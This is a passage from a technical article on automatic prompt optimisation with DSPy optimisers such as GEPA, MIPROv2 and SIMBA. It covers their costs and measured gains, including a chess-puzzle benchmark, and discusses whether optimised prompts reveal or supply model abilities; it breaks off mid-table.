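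Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. The average score was 61.3% with GEPA's rule and 54.9% when the search always continued from the best candidate. GEPA can also merge two candidates, for instance by taking the query instruction from one and the answer instruction from the other. With their settings, merging slightly raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score and lowered Qwen3 8B's.

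DSPy's version uses three training examples for each rewrite by default, so the test is very crude. If each run has an independent 50% chance of success, a new instruction that changes nothing still has a 34% chance of scoring higher than the old one on three examples. An instruction that raises the true success rate to 70% has only a 54% chance of scoring higher. The test mainly avoids full evaluations of hopeless candidates, and most of the selection happens on the validation set.

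Models also may not learn what they seem to learn from feedback. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve prompts for science questions, puzzles about liars and problems with invented arithmetic operations. In some runs they put wrong answers into the feedback. If the model were learning from its specific mistakes, this should have lowered test accuracy considerably, but they found no significant drop, though their tests could have missed a small one. They think the optimised prompts mostly contained general advice, such as to write out the reasoning or avoid answering "unknown", which doesn't depend on the right answer to any particular question.

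Melcer and colleagues studied methods simpler than GEPA, applied to single prompts rather than pipelines. The HotPotQA instruction above is more specific than "think step by step". Still, a higher score after a rewrite shows only that the new instruction works better on those questions. The model's diagnosis of the old failures may have been wrong.

### What the search costs

The three methods cost about the same on a small task. The table assumes a two-module pipeline, 100 validation examples and, for the bootstrapping in random search, a 40% pass rate.

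| Optimiser | What it changes | Program runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 16 candidates | Demonstrations | about 1,800 |
| MIPROv2, 40 trials | Demonstrations and instructions | about 2,200, plus bootstrapping |
| GEPA, medium setting | Instructions | about 1,700 |

Random search needs 16 × 100 runs for scoring and about 160 for bootstrapping. MIPROv2 needs 40 × 35 runs for its small batches and 8 × 100 for full evaluations. The GEPA figure comes from DSPy, where GEPA's light and heavy settings take about 1,330 and 2,045 runs. Any of these searches would take 5,000 to 7,000 model calls on the castle pipeline.

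Researchers often use more runs. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave their optimisers 10,000 to 25,000 program runs, equivalent to 20 to 50 full evaluations on 500 training examples. Agrawal and colleagues used 1,839 to 7,051 runs per task for GEPA and 24,000 for the reinforcement learning they compared it with, which changes the model's weights. Most of GEPA's runs were for validation, and it needed only 79 to 737 runs on training examples to reach its best results.

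Besides running the program, GEPA calls a model to rewrite instructions, about 12 to 36 times at the medium setting. Developers often use a stronger model for this than for the pipeline itself, and DSPy's developers warn that these few calls can cost more than all the program runs.

### Why newer optimisers rewrite instructions

In 2024, DSPy's developers recommended random search to anyone who didn't know where to start. A DSPy guide still online in March 2026 based its advice on the amount of data and did not list GEPA. It recommended BootstrapFewShot for about 10 examples, random search for 50 or more, and MIPROv2 for 200 or more if the developer could run at least 40 trials.

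By June 2026 GEPA had become the usual starting point. In DSPy's introductory course, the lesson after *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* covers GEPA, and DSPy's *Where to go next* presents BootstrapFewShot and MIPROv2 as alternatives for tasks that GEPA doesn't suit. The developers recommend GEPA particularly for tasks where the metric can give detailed feedback.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, working mostly with the small model Llama-3-8B, found that optimising demonstrations alone usually beat optimising instructions alone. A year later, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA, which does not change demonstrations, beat MIPROv2 on all six tasks and with both models they tested. They attribute this mainly to newer models being better at following instructions and analysing their own mistakes, but also to GEPA's design.

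Instructions are also shorter than demonstrations. A demonstration for the castle pipeline's answer module includes whole Wikipedia passages, and the developer pays for that text every time the module runs. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's.

Some rules are also easier to state than to show. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues made a version of HotPotQA in which the required format of an answer depended on whether it was a person, a date, a place or something else. An instruction can list all of these cases, while three or four demonstrations can't cover them. This was the only task where optimising instructions alone beat optimising demonstrations alone.

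Perhaps the biggest advantage of rewriting instructions is that it can learn from failure. Bootstrapping gets nothing from a question the pipeline never answers correctly. GEPA learns mostly from such questions, and by default DSPy omits runs with a perfect score from the rewriting model's input. This makes GEPA attractive for hard tasks, although a new instruction still has to raise the score on a few examples before it enters the pool, which is easier if the metric gives partial credit.

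GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 doesn't show that instructions are better than demonstrations, because the two optimisers differ in many ways, including GEPA's use of written feedback. Agrawal and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running MIPROv2 on GPT-4.1 Mini with and without demonstrations. The average scores were close, at 58.7% with demonstrations and 57.1% without. But demonstrations raised the score on HotPotQA from 38.0% to 58.0%, and lowered it from 91.9% to 83.4% on PUPA, a test of getting help from an outside model without revealing private information.

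A developer can optimise both demonstrations and instructions by bootstrapping the demonstrations first and then running GEPA on the instructions. SIMBA, another of the newer DSPy optimisers, combines them in one search. At each step it runs the program six times on each of 32 training examples and looks for questions where some runs score much better than others. It then chooses at random whether to add a successful run as a demonstration or have a model write a rule about what to do. Because the pipeline does well on these questions only some of the time, SIMBA's demonstrations should be less biased towards easy questions than BootstrapFewShot's. With the default settings, its eight steps take up to about 3,300 program runs, and it then scores up to seven candidate programs on the whole training set.

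## How much do scores change, and when does optimisation fail?

The first published results for bootstrapped demonstrations showed large gains. Later studies, which covered more tasks and newer models, found that gains were typically smaller, that scores fell in many cases, and that some searches failed to improve on the starting prompt.

### The early results

In 2023, Khattab and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer GSM8K maths problems using a single call that took a question and returned an answer. It got 25.2% of the test questions right without demonstrations and 61.7% after two rounds of bootstrapping. As with Llama2-13b-chat, much of the increase probably came from demonstrations that led the model to write out its working.

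A program that prompted the model for a chain of thought from the start scored 72.9% with bootstrapped demonstrations and 72.4% with demonstrations whose reasoning people had written. The difference is about seven questions out of 1,300, so the two effectively tied. The tie was good news for developers because the model's own reasoning had required no labelling work.

On HotPotQA, a pipeline much like the castle pipeline improved from 31.2% to 39.6% on 1,000 test questions. The prompt for the lower score already included plain labelled examples, so the gain over a prompt with no demonstrations may have been larger. Better searching explains only part of the gain, because the share of questions for which GPT-3.5 found both of the passages it needed rose by only 3 points, from 40.8% to 43.8%. The metric accepted only exact matches, so some of the improvement may have come from giving answers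 in the expected form.

The paper's abstract gives larger figures, reporting that bootstrapping generally beat standard few-shot prompting by over 25% for GPT-3.5 and over 65% for Llama2-13b-chat. These appear to be relative gains, which look bigger than gains in percentage points. For example, a rise from 31.2% to 39.6% is 8.4 points, or 27%. The abstract's figures also rest largely on the development questions, where scores were higher than on the test set.

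On GSM8K, the bootstrapped chain-of-thought program scored 80.3% on the development questions and 72.9% on the test questions, a fall of 7.4 points. The optimiser used the development questions to choose demonstrations, but this explains little of the fall, because the version with human-written reasoning used randomly chosen examples and still fell by 6.2 points. The development questions were probably easier for the model. They came from GSM8K's public training set, and GPT-3.5 may have seen some of them in training, as OpenAI has acknowledged for GPT-4.

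A year later, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks with Llama-3-8B. The table shows test scores in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Original prompt | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic with negations) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HoVer (finding evidence) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
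| HotPotQA with format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris (flower species) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris, misspelt instruction | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease (yes or no) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

The instructions come from the instruction-only version of MIPRO, the demonstrations from random search, and the last column from the full method.

The gains on Iris and heart disease are very large, but they are special cases. In the Iris task, the model has to identify which of three species a flower belongs to from its measurements. The original instruction doesn't specify which measurements go with which species, so without demonstrations the model has to rely on what it learned about irises in training. Each demonstration contains a real flower's measurements and its correct species, which is new information that a better-worded instruction can't easily replace.

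The heart disease result is even stranger, because the original prompt scored 26.8% on a yes-or-no question, where guessing would score 50%. If every answer had been a clear yes or no, reversing them all would have scored 73.2%. So the model was either systematically favouring the wrong answer or answering in a form that the metric rejected. A few examples could fix either problem without teaching the model much about heart disease.

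On the other tasks, except Iris with the misspelt instruction, the full method added between 10 and 17 points. The runs on ScoNe and HoVer also used a much stronger model, GPT-4o, as the teacher.

### What a typical gain looks like

In *LangProBe*, Tan, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested more than 2,000 combinations of tasks, programs, optimisers and models. The programs ranged from a single model call to pipelines that searched for documents or criticised their own drafts.

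For the three Llama models in the study, the median relative gain was between 6.3% and 18.1%, depending on the optimiser. A program that starts at 50% would typically end up between 53% and 59%. In the best tenth of cases, the minimum gain ranged from 80% to 123% across optimisers. One of the large gains was again on heart disease, where Llama-3.2-3B went from 26.3% to 76.3%. Relative gains look larger when the starting score is low, since an extra 10 points is a 100% gain from 10% but only a 12.5% gain from 80%.

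Some optimised programs did worse than the originals. Tan and colleagues attribute this to prompts that suited the validation set but not the test set. The problem was worst with RuleInfer, an optimiser of their own that writes general rules from the demonstrations that worked. Some of those rules didn't hold for new questions.

They also found that the choice of program mattered a lot. Multi-step programs helped most when the task needed something the model couldn't know, such as a document, a list of permitted labels or an unusual answer format. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, those programs often added little or nothing before optimisation. Developers train models for this kind of task, so arranging calls cleverly may add less.

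Newer models still gain on some pipelines. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, ran several optimisers on six tasks with Qwen3 8B. GEPA raised the average score from 51.1% to 62.5%, and MIPROv2 raised it to 57.6%. Most of GEPA's improvement came from the two tasks that involve searching Wikipedia, HotPotQA (40.3% to 63.3%) and HoVer (33.7% to 53.3%). On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, GEPA added only 2 points, MIPROv2 added nothing, and a GEPA variant that merges candidates cut the score from 38.6% to 29.1%.

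Chen also tried a simpler method, to see how much the elaborate ones contribute. A model writes an instruction from a few random training examples. The method tests it on some validation questions and keeps it if it beats the best so far. It doesn't read the traces or learn from earlier failures. On GPT-4.1 Mini it averaged 61.1% over the six tasks, about the same as GEPA, with 55% fewer runs.

The tie comes from a single run, and the two methods differed on individual tasks. GEPA was 6 points better on HotPotQA, for instance, while the simple method did better on instruction following. Still, the tie suggests that much of an optimiser's gain comes from trying several reasonable prompts and keeping the best one.

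### Worse than the original half the time

The most pessimistic evidence comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*. They ran six optimisers three times each on four tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored below the zero-shot prompt.

The odds depended heavily on the task, so "coin flip" is a slightly misleading description. On one of the four tasks, all six optimisers raised the average score, by up to 6.8 points. If all 18 runs on that task beat the zero-shot prompt, then 35 of the 54 runs on the other three tasks, or 65%, scored below it.

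Optimising prompts for Amazon's Nova Lite lowered its scores more often than it raised them. Of the 24 average scores from six optimisers on four tasks, 14 were below the zero-shot prompt's score, 7 were above it and 3 were level with it. The biggest gain was 2.1 points, and the biggest loss was 4.4 points, from bootstrapped demonstrations on WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users.

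Zhang and colleagues also tested whether modules need to be optimised jointly. In the previous section's imagined castle pipeline, improving either module's prompt alone left the score at 40%, but improving both raised it to 60%. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one change depends on the other. To look for interactions in real pipelines, Zhang and colleagues took ten prompts for each of two modules and ran all 100 combinations, for 18,000 evaluations in total.

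For prompt i in the first module and prompt j in the second, the interaction is

Iᵢⱼ = Yᵢⱼ − Yᵢ − Yⱼ + Y

where Yᵢⱼ is the average score of that combination, Yᵢ and Yⱼ are the average scores of all combinations that include each prompt, and Y is the overall average. If the two prompts simply add their effects, the result is zero. For the improved castle pipeline it is 60 − 50 − 50 + 45 = 5 points.

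They found no sign of interactions beyond what chance would produce. If this holds generally, developers could optimise each module separately, which is a far smaller search. However, the test pools all 100 combinations, so it detects widespread interactions well but is bad at finding a single unusually good pair, which is all an optimiser needs. Interactions may also be stronger in pipelines that search, because the query determines what the answer module reads.

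The revised version of *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* offers the explanation that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes it respond in much the same way however the request is worded. Rewording a prompt would then change little, and two rewordings would have little chance to interact. This is plausible for a request such as "summarise this article", but it fits less well with Chen's results, where rewritten instructions added about 20 points to two search pipelines. Those instructions could tell the model how to search, which is more than a change of wording.

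The study has other limits. Each optimiser had only 20 training questions. The bootstrapping method was a reimplementation in the style of DSPy, and the six optimisers did not include MIPROv2 or GEPA. One of the six, PROSE, was the team's own design, with a scoring rule meant to favour reliable prompts, but it was no more reliable than the other five.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps when a task rewards a format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default. They propose a ten-minute test for whether a task has this kind of room for improvement. However, they checked the test on the same four tasks that suggested the idea, and only one of those tasks showed a consistent gain.

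### Eight models play chess

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test with more data and standard DSPy optimisers. It uses 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half for optimisation and half for testing. The model receives a position as text, with a list of the legal moves, and must return the best one. Puzzles take one to five moves, and the model must get every move right.

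All eight models started with the same instruction: "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The researchers ran six optimisers three times on each model, except for SIMBA, which couldn't run on one of them, for a total of 141 runs. A stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the new instructions for the optimisers that needed them. It solved 55.4% of the test puzzles, which left plenty of room for improvement.

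The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Original prompt | BootstrapFewShot | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 (SIMBA) |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 9.3 (GEPA) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.4 (GEPA) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 12.3 (GEPA) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 14.6 | 16.3 (GEPA) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 32.4 | 33.9 (SIMBA) |
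| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 23.2 | 31.7 (none better) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 32.7 (SIMBA) |

Of the 47 pairings of a model and an optimiser, 25 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and 2 left it the same. In the remaining 4, the optimiser returned the original prompt in all three runs. Across all pairings, 21 of the 141 runs returned the original prompt, which is the right outcome when a search finds nothing better.

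Four models improved significantly with at least one optimiser: Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite. Across all the pairings, 14 gains passed the significance test. If optimisation did nothing, about two would pass by chance, so most of these gains are probably real. Apart from Flash Lite's, the gains are small, at two points or less.

Flash Lite gained 7.6 points with SIMBA. SIMBA's prompts averaged 930 characters, mostly examples, while BootstrapFewShot's were about 4,500 characters long and helped slightly less. Better formatting probably explains only a small part of the gain. About 5% of the model's original moves were illegal or unreadable, and by a rough estimate, fixing them all would add about two points.

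The largest loss was bigger than the largest gain. BootstrapFewShot cut Luna's score by 8.5 points, from 31.7% to 23.2%. This optimiser never compares its finished prompt with the original, so it can return a worse one. Random search makes the same kind of demonstrations but does make this comparison, and on Luna it kept the original prompt in all three runs. Even with the comparison, random search lowered Muse's score by 1.3 points.

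The demonstrations may have hurt Luna's performance by making it reason less before each move. Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per move with the original prompt, while Flash Lite wrote 14. The demonstrations show a position followed immediately by a move, which could lead a model that usually works through the position to answer quickly.

Optimisation also changed the ranking. Flash Lite started more than five points behind Luna and Muse and finished ahead of both. Its 1.1-point lead over Muse is within the normal variation between runs, and its lead over Luna is 2.2 points. It also costs about a tenth as much per move as either, at least with the original prompts. The weakest models stayed far behind with every optimiser.

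### Do optimised prompts work elsewhere?

Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt from each of seven models and tested it on the other seven models in the study. The eighth model, Luna, had no new prompt to transfer because its best one was the original. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised the score, 16 lowered it and 2 made no difference.

The most useful prompt was the one optimised for Jev, one of the weakest models, which picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text. This prompt raised the scores of all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. DeepSeek solved 17.6% of the puzzles with it, compared with 16.3% with the best prompt optimised for DeepSeek. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the largest gain for its own model, lowered the scores of five of the other seven.

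So a prompt can contain advice that helps many models, or it can correct a weakness that only one of them has. DeepSeek's result also shows that an optimiser can miss a better prompt, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model can't score higher.

The researchers also had three of the improved models play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, from ten starting positions. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's own choice. The average loss per move fell slightly for all three models, but none of the drops was statistically significant. DeepSeek was checkmated in 6 of 30 games, down from 9, and Qwen in 9, down from 14. This might be a real improvement, but 30 games are too few to tell. Most positions in a game have no winning trick to find, so a prompt that helps with puzzles may not help much there.

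### What predicts a gain?

#### The model's default behaviour

Optimisation helps most when the model can already do something useful but doesn't do it unless prompted. GPT-3.5 could write out its working on maths problems, and its score more than doubled once the prompt led it to do so.

Bootstrapping raises scores less when the program already asks the model to reason step by step. In Khattab and colleagues' tests on GSM8K development questions, it raised GPT-3.5's score by 41 points with a program that answered directly, 30 points with one that wrote a chain of thought, and 18 points with one that compared five chains of thought. The gains for Llama2-13b-chat were 30, 17 and 8 points.

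Part of this is simply that a better program leaves fewer mistakes to correct. Chen uses a measure that allows for it, the share of errors removed:

(new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

By this measure, bootstrapping helped all three programs about equally with GPT-3.5, removing between 51% and 61% of the errors. With Llama2-13b-chat it removed 33%, 23% and 12%. So for the weaker model, the better programs do seem to have already provided some of the improvement that demonstrations would otherwise have provided. The comparison slightly favours the direct program, which had two rounds of bootstrapping while the others had one.

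Models that reason at length by default may have less to gain for the same reason. In the chess study, neither Luna nor Muse improved significantly, while four of the six other models did. Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, saw something similar with prompts for predicting events. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 with the control prompt and 21.5 and 19.7 with two optimised ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 20.3 with the control prompt and 16.3 and 18.1 with prompts optimised for it. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence.

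#### The room for improvement

A better prompt doesn't always raise a low score. GPT-4o Mini solved only 5.8% of the chess puzzles, and no optimiser improved its score. It probably can't find the winning moves with any prompt. For three of the models that did improve, the gains came almost entirely on puzzles rated below 2,200 on a scale calibrated on human players. Many of the harder puzzles need three or more correct moves in a row, so a model can play some moves better and still fail the puzzle.

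The effect of optimisation also depends on the starting prompt. The Iris instruction misspelt "versicolor" as "versicolour", and rewriting the instructions raised the score from 32.0% to 56.7%. With the correct spelling, the same optimiser lowered the score from 40.9% to 36.4%. A large gain can therefore mean that the original prompt was bad. But an optimiser can also fail to repair a bad prompt. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%.

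An optimiser needs a task where different prompts get noticeably different results. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) express this in *p1* by splitting the variation in scores into real differences between prompts and randomness in the model's responses. The randomness would appear even if every prompt were equally good. An optimiser can exploit only the differences between prompts, but the scores it uses combine both kinds of variation.

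#### The number of labelled examples

More examples reduce the random part. Suppose an optimiser tries 16 prompts and keeps the one with the best validation score. Let s be the standard deviation of the prompts' true scores, in percentage points, and let n be the number of validation questions. If the model gets about half of them right, chance adds a standard deviation of 50/√n points to each measured score. On average, the winner's true score then exceeds that of a typical candidate by about

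1.77 × s² / √(s² + 2500/n)

The 1.77 is how many standard deviations the highest of 16 random draws lies above the mean, on average. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that luck affects each prompt independently. It gives these gains, in percentage points:

| True spread between prompts (s) | 20 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
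| 8 points | 8.2 | 12.0 | 13.6 |

The gain from optimisation depends more on the task than on the number of example questions. Even 20 questions are enough for a substantial gain when prompts differ a lot, but 500 yield only 2.4 points when they hardly differ.

These are gains over a typical candidate, and the original prompt may be better than that. If it is one point better, an optimiser that uses 20 questions to pick among new prompts with a spread of 2 points will on average return a prompt slightly worse than the original. We would then expect results like those for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three tasks out of four. Including the original among the candidates helps, but with so few questions a worse prompt will often beat it by luck.

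## Does a better prompt reveal an ability or supply one?

What a gain from an optimised prompt implies about a model's abilities depends on the source of the gain. Most prompt optimisers leave the model's weights unchanged, but this doesn't show that the model could already do the task, because a prompt containing the test answers would leave the weights unchanged too. Gains have at least four possible sources: the format of the answer, room to reason, information about the task, and knowledge or methods from outside the model.

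### Right answers that the scorer missed

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company SAP, gives an example from GSM8K. Tom starts with 50 trees. Every year he plants 10 and chops down 2, and after ten years 30% of his trees die. A model with 8 billion parameters correctly worked out that he had 50 + 80 = 130 trees, lost 39 and had 91 left. It ended its reply by saying that Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years. The scoring program took the last number, 10, as the model's answer and marked it wrong.

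An optimiser then rewrote the instruction and added a request to highlight the final answer at the end. The model did the same calculation, finished with 91 and was marked correct. Its score on 300 test questions rose from 81.3% to 93.0%, though some of that rise may have other causes.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found the same fault in widely used evaluation software. They told models to put the final answer in a box, but the software scored the last number in the reply. When they scored the boxed number for every prompt, eight demonstrations gave recent models about the same score as none, or a lower one. Much of the apparent benefit of demonstrations had come from getting models to end with the answer, where the software looked for it.

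A model that fails where other models succeed may have a problem of this kind. In another of the SAP tests, models had to extract data from delivery notes. One commercial model scored 24.6%, while three others scored between 60% and 77%. It had been returning "null" where it should have returned data. With a new instruction it scored 73.1%, so it could evidently already read delivery notes.

### Room to reason

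Bootstrapping also raised scores on maths problems when the program asked only for an answer. Khattab and colleagues inspected the prompts behind those gains and found that the model had started to use the answer field for reasoning. The prompt they print has a single demonstration, a shopping problem about shorts and shirts, with a full calculation where the program expected a number. The scorer read only the last number, so the model could show its working and still be marked correct. The same rule made the scorer miss a correct answer in the tree example.

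Another of the paper's programs explicitly asked for reasoning and, without any demonstrations, scored 26.7% with Llama2-13b-chat and 50.0% with GPT-3.5. Two rounds of bootstrapping had raised the direct program's score from 7.0% to 37.3% with Llama2-13b-chat and from 24.0% to 64.7% with GPT-3.5. So for both models, asking for reasoning without examples produced about two thirds of the gain that bootstrapping did.

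This looks like a revealed ability, as long as we specify which ability. Many people can multiply three-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads. The original score measured something like mental arithmetic, and the optimised score measured something like arithmetic on paper. Both are real measurements, and a developer who can accept the extra text will care about the second.

### Conventions that nobody could guess

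Some questions don't contain enough information to determine the expected answer. In an SAP test called Text-to-SQL, the model has to turn requests about business data into a structured format. For the request "Count Product and Location by Store", the expected answer calls the calculation "Dimension Count". Nothing in the request suggests that name, and all five examples in the original prompt are about averages.

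With that prompt, one model surrounded its answer with explanations, which caused an error in the scoring program, so it scored zero. The optimised prompt included an instruction to leave out the explanations, and the model's score on the question rose to 60%, a gain that came from format. The new prompt also contained "Dimension Count", but as the name of a field, and the model still wrote "Count". A demonstration with a count in it would probably have fixed this.

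Such a demonstration reveals an ability and also supplies information. The model may already be good at picking out what a request refers to, but it has to be given SAP's name for a calculation. If the score is meant to predict how the model will do in a product, the prompt should include the naming convention, because the product's prompt will. If the score is meant to measure skill at interpreting requests, the original score was too low.

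### Knowledge from a teacher or from labels

The DSPy paper's clearest example of supplying an ability rather than revealing one involves fine-tuning. Khattab and colleagues trained the 770-million-parameter T5-Large on successful runs from two pipelines that used Llama2-13b-chat. The fine-tuned model answered 39.3% of the HotPotQA development questions correctly. Fine-tuning changed its weights, so the score is for a new model that learned its method from a teacher 17 times its size.

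A stronger teacher, or a stronger model that helps write the instructions, as GPT-4o did in the SAP study, can also pass on a method through a prompt. But the stronger model may have little to add. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models worked solutions by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These solutions generally worked better than ordinary demonstrations but rarely better than a prompt with no demonstrations. Some older or very small models, such as LLaMA2-7B, did gain from ordinary demonstrations even with corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues think the examples supplied reasoning steps that those models struggled to produce themselves.

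Labels are another outside source of information. In pure bootstrapping, they affect the demonstrations only through the filter, which accepts or rejects each run. Over ten runs, the labels therefore add at most ten bits of information. That is far too little to specify how to do arithmetic, so the method in a self-written maths demonstration must come from the model.

But a few bits can be enough for a simpler task. In the Iris task from the previous section, a handful of accepted demonstrations show roughly where one species ends and the next begins, even if the model got each one right by guessing. Self-written demonstrations can therefore contain knowledge that came from people.

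### Do demonstrations teach, or only remind?

Researchers can test what demonstrations contribute by putting wrong answers in them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, and the demonstrations kept most of their benefit.

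Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups tested. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels, instead of pairs, most of the benefit disappeared. The models seemed to use the demonstrations to find out what sort of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them, while the ability to tell a positive review from a negative one came from training.

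This is strong evidence for the view that a better prompt reveals an ability. A developer with no labels could attach random ones to real inputs and get nearly the full few-shot score. Min and colleagues conclude that the models could do more without labelled data than the usual zero-shot scores suggested.

But random labels contain no rule to learn, so the experiment can't show what a model would do if the demonstrations contained a new one. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes later work that separates recognising a familiar task from learning a new mapping between inputs and labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested the second ability by reversing every label, so that "positive" meant negative. The average accuracy of one large OpenAI model fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was following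 the reversed rule against what it had learned in training. Small models barely changed their answers.

Large models also did well when "foo" and "bar" replaced the real labels, which forces a model to work out the rule from the examples. So by 2023 the largest models could learn a rule from a prompt, which Min and colleagues' results had made look unlikely. Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at learning the foo and bar labels, but it also made them less likely to follow reversed ones.

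*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models never learn reversed labels. One of its main figures, that exactly zero answers matched both the true label and the reversed one, doesn't support this, because no answer can match both. Better evidence is that about 52% of answers on two sentiment tests matched the reversed labels. That is close to chance, so the demonstrations confused these models without teaching them the new rule.

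Demonstrations can also hide an ability. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaced some film-review examples with negated versions, such as "I can't say" that a film is wonderful, and changed the labels to match. Every demonstration was still correct, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the score with no demonstrations. The models could judge ordinary reviews, but the negated examples seem to have led them to treat ordinary reviews as negated too.

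### Which changes to a prompt help?

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied individual edits using 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from the logs of DSPy's MIPROv2 optimiser, covering five models and 11 benchmarks. They compared the change in accuracy for edits with and without a given feature, adjusting for factors such as the length of the earlier prompt. Four associations between features and changes in accuracy remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

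| Change to the prompt | Type of task | Associated difference |
|---|---|---|
| More encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |
| More redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential | −6.0 points |
| Added directives such as "make sure to" | Maths | −10.3 points |
| Added requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

Sequential tasks include joining the last letters of several words. The first and last rows fit the idea of room to reason, because one kind of edit encourages the model to reason through the problem and the other may cut that reasoning short.

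The maths result is less reliable. It comes mostly from MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points, against −1.9 on GSM8K. The models already scored about 97% on maths, so no edit could raise their scores much. One added directive asked the models to explain how they reached the solution. If those explanations came after the answer, the tree problem could again account for some of the lost points.

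GPT-4o rated how much redundant information each prompt contained, and Gong and Wen used word count as a check on those ratings. The two measures disagree. On the same sequential tasks, more redundant information went with lower scores, but longer prompts went with scores 9.7 points higher. Gong and Wen also found some similar patterns in 17,708 pairs from two other optimisers, where longer prompts again went with higher scores on sequential tasks. All of these results are observational. Optimisers tend to add directives after a prompt has failed, so a directive may be a sign that the case was already difficult.

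### What counts as being able to do something?

Philosophers have long connected ability with trying. Roughly, a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. In one version for language models, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, including some prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model is trying when the best explanation of its output is that it is attempting the task, which doesn't require any inner effort.

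Changing the question can test whether the model is attempting the task. If it is, its answer should change when the correct answer changes and stay the same when only the wording does. Suppose Tom starts with 60 trees instead of 50, so the correct answer is now 98. A model that is solving the problem will output 98, but the scorer would still pick out 10. In that case the model passes the test, and the error is in the scoring.

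The account also handles conventions well. A model that has never seen "Dimension Count" attempts a slightly different task, which is to describe the request in some sensible format. Its failure at SAP's version therefore doesn't count against it, and a demonstration changes which task it attempts. On reasoning problems, the model attempts the same task before and after the prompt changes, but it succeeds more often when it can write out its working. Since some prompt allows this, the model has the capability, at least for the kinds of problem it then solves reliably, though a score of 37% is too low to count as reliable across the whole test.

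The account has more trouble with prompts that supply outside knowledge. It rightly excludes a prompt containing the test answers, because the model would still copy the old answer if a question were changed to have a different one. But it doesn't exclude a prompt containing a textbook chapter or labelled examples of irises. With those examples in the prompt, the model's answers depend on the flowers' measurements, as they should, so the model counts as able to identify irises even though it may have known almost nothing about them before.

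That seems too generous. The best remedy is to include the conditions in the claim and say that the model can identify irises when given a few labelled examples. This ability is real and often useful, but it is different from knowing about irises, and a score obtained with labelled examples is not evidence of that knowledge.

Evaluators also risk excusing every failure as a case where the model didn't attempt the task. They should decide what counts as an attempt before looking at the scores, and report how many answers that rule excluded. If it excluded 95 answers out of 100, success on the other five is weak evidence of ability.

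### Telling the sources apart

Three controls would separate most of these cases. The first is to rescore the original answers with a more lenient parser, the part of the scoring program that finds the answer in the reply. The second is to scramble the content of the demonstrations while keeping their layout. The third is to use the model as its own teacher and have it write its own instructions. The table shows how each control should affect the gain if the gain comes entirely from one source.

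| Source of the gain | Lenient parser | Scrambled demonstrations | Own teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
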